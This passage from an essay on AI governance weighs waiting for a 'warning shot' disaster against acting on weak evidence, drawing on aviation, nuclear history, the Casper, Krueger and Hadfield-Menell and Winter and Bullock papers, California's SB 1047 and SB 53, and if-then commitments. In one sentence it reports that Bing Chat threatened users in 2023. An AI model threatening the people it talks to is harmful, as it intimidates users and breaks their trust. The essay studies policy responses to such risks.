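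In aviation, a defence against hijacking created a new danger. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted strong cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The doors were still a reasonable response to hijacking, and after the crash many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times. The first event shaped the rules, but a later one could still change them. Similarly, the Grok scandal did not prevent politicians from reacting to later AI events.

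The agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis show that near misses can carry political weight, so Leicht's view that they have very little is too strong as a general rule. Kennedy and Khrushchev had spent days trying to avoid a nuclear war, which made the danger much more vivid to them than a report would have. An AI model that fails a safety test before release frightens almost nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face breach falls between these cases, since it led to hearings and voluntary pauses but no law.

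Other campaigners think leaders could act without any disaster. Most dangers that governments regulate kill other people, but an AI catastrophe might kill the leaders too. These campaigners argue that leaders who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Supporters point out that governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one.

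That history also shows the main problem with the argument. American and British leaders believed early warnings about the atomic bomb, and they responded by building one before Germany could. After the war, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan, and fear of nuclear destruction did not lead the two governments to agree on another way to control the weapons. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone might restrict it, or might decide it is safest to develop it before an enemy does. Fear for their own lives gives rival leaders a reason to talk, but each also needs assurance that the other will keep to a limit.

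These arguments don't justify relying on a warning shot. A government that waits for one needs a limited disaster to come before a larger one, the public to interpret it correctly, and an effective rule to follow in time. If each had a 60 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the plan would work about 22 per cent of the time. The figures are invented, but each condition that could fail lowers the plan's chance of working.

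### Acting before there is proof

The alternative is to act on weaker evidence, and people disagree about how much evidence a rule requires. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In an article that year, seventeen researchers argued that policies involving a large commitment should address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

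In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what they can easily measure, which excludes many effects on society. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Many AI researchers work for or receive money from companies that regulation would affect. The paper adds that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

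A record without disasters can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 5 per cent, it would still have had a 63 per cent chance of completing all nine.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting employees who expose violations. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States one.

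Newsom's later decisions fit this distinction. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Most of the fifteen measures would produce information about AI models and the companies that make them, but much less about lost skills or young people whom employers never hired.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that governments are bad at predicting technology, so early rules may address the wrong harm. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that soon became mostly obsolete as personal computers spread. Such rules can also be hard to remove, and they can do harm themselves. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. They add that restricting AI could sacrifice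 benefits as large as the risks, since an advanced system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

Even so, Winter and Bullock recommend that governments spend heavily on preparation now, while placing few burdens on companies. Governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If they wait until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

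Both sides want governments to gather information immediately, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. But information will not stop a catastrophe that arrives before anyone uses it. At some point a government has to decide whether to restrict a model that has not yet hurt anyone. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can restrict a technology before it does harm when they can describe the injury precisely and give up little by preventing it, but neither condition clearly holds for advanced AI.

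One compromise is Holden Karnofsky's idea of an "if-then" commitment, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss. A developer agrees in advance to shut a model down if tests show that it has a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The commitment can take effect without a disaster, and it places little burden on the developer if the ability never appears. But someone has to think of the ability beforehand and design a reliable test for it. Unless the commitment is law, the developer can also abandon it when a test detects the ability.
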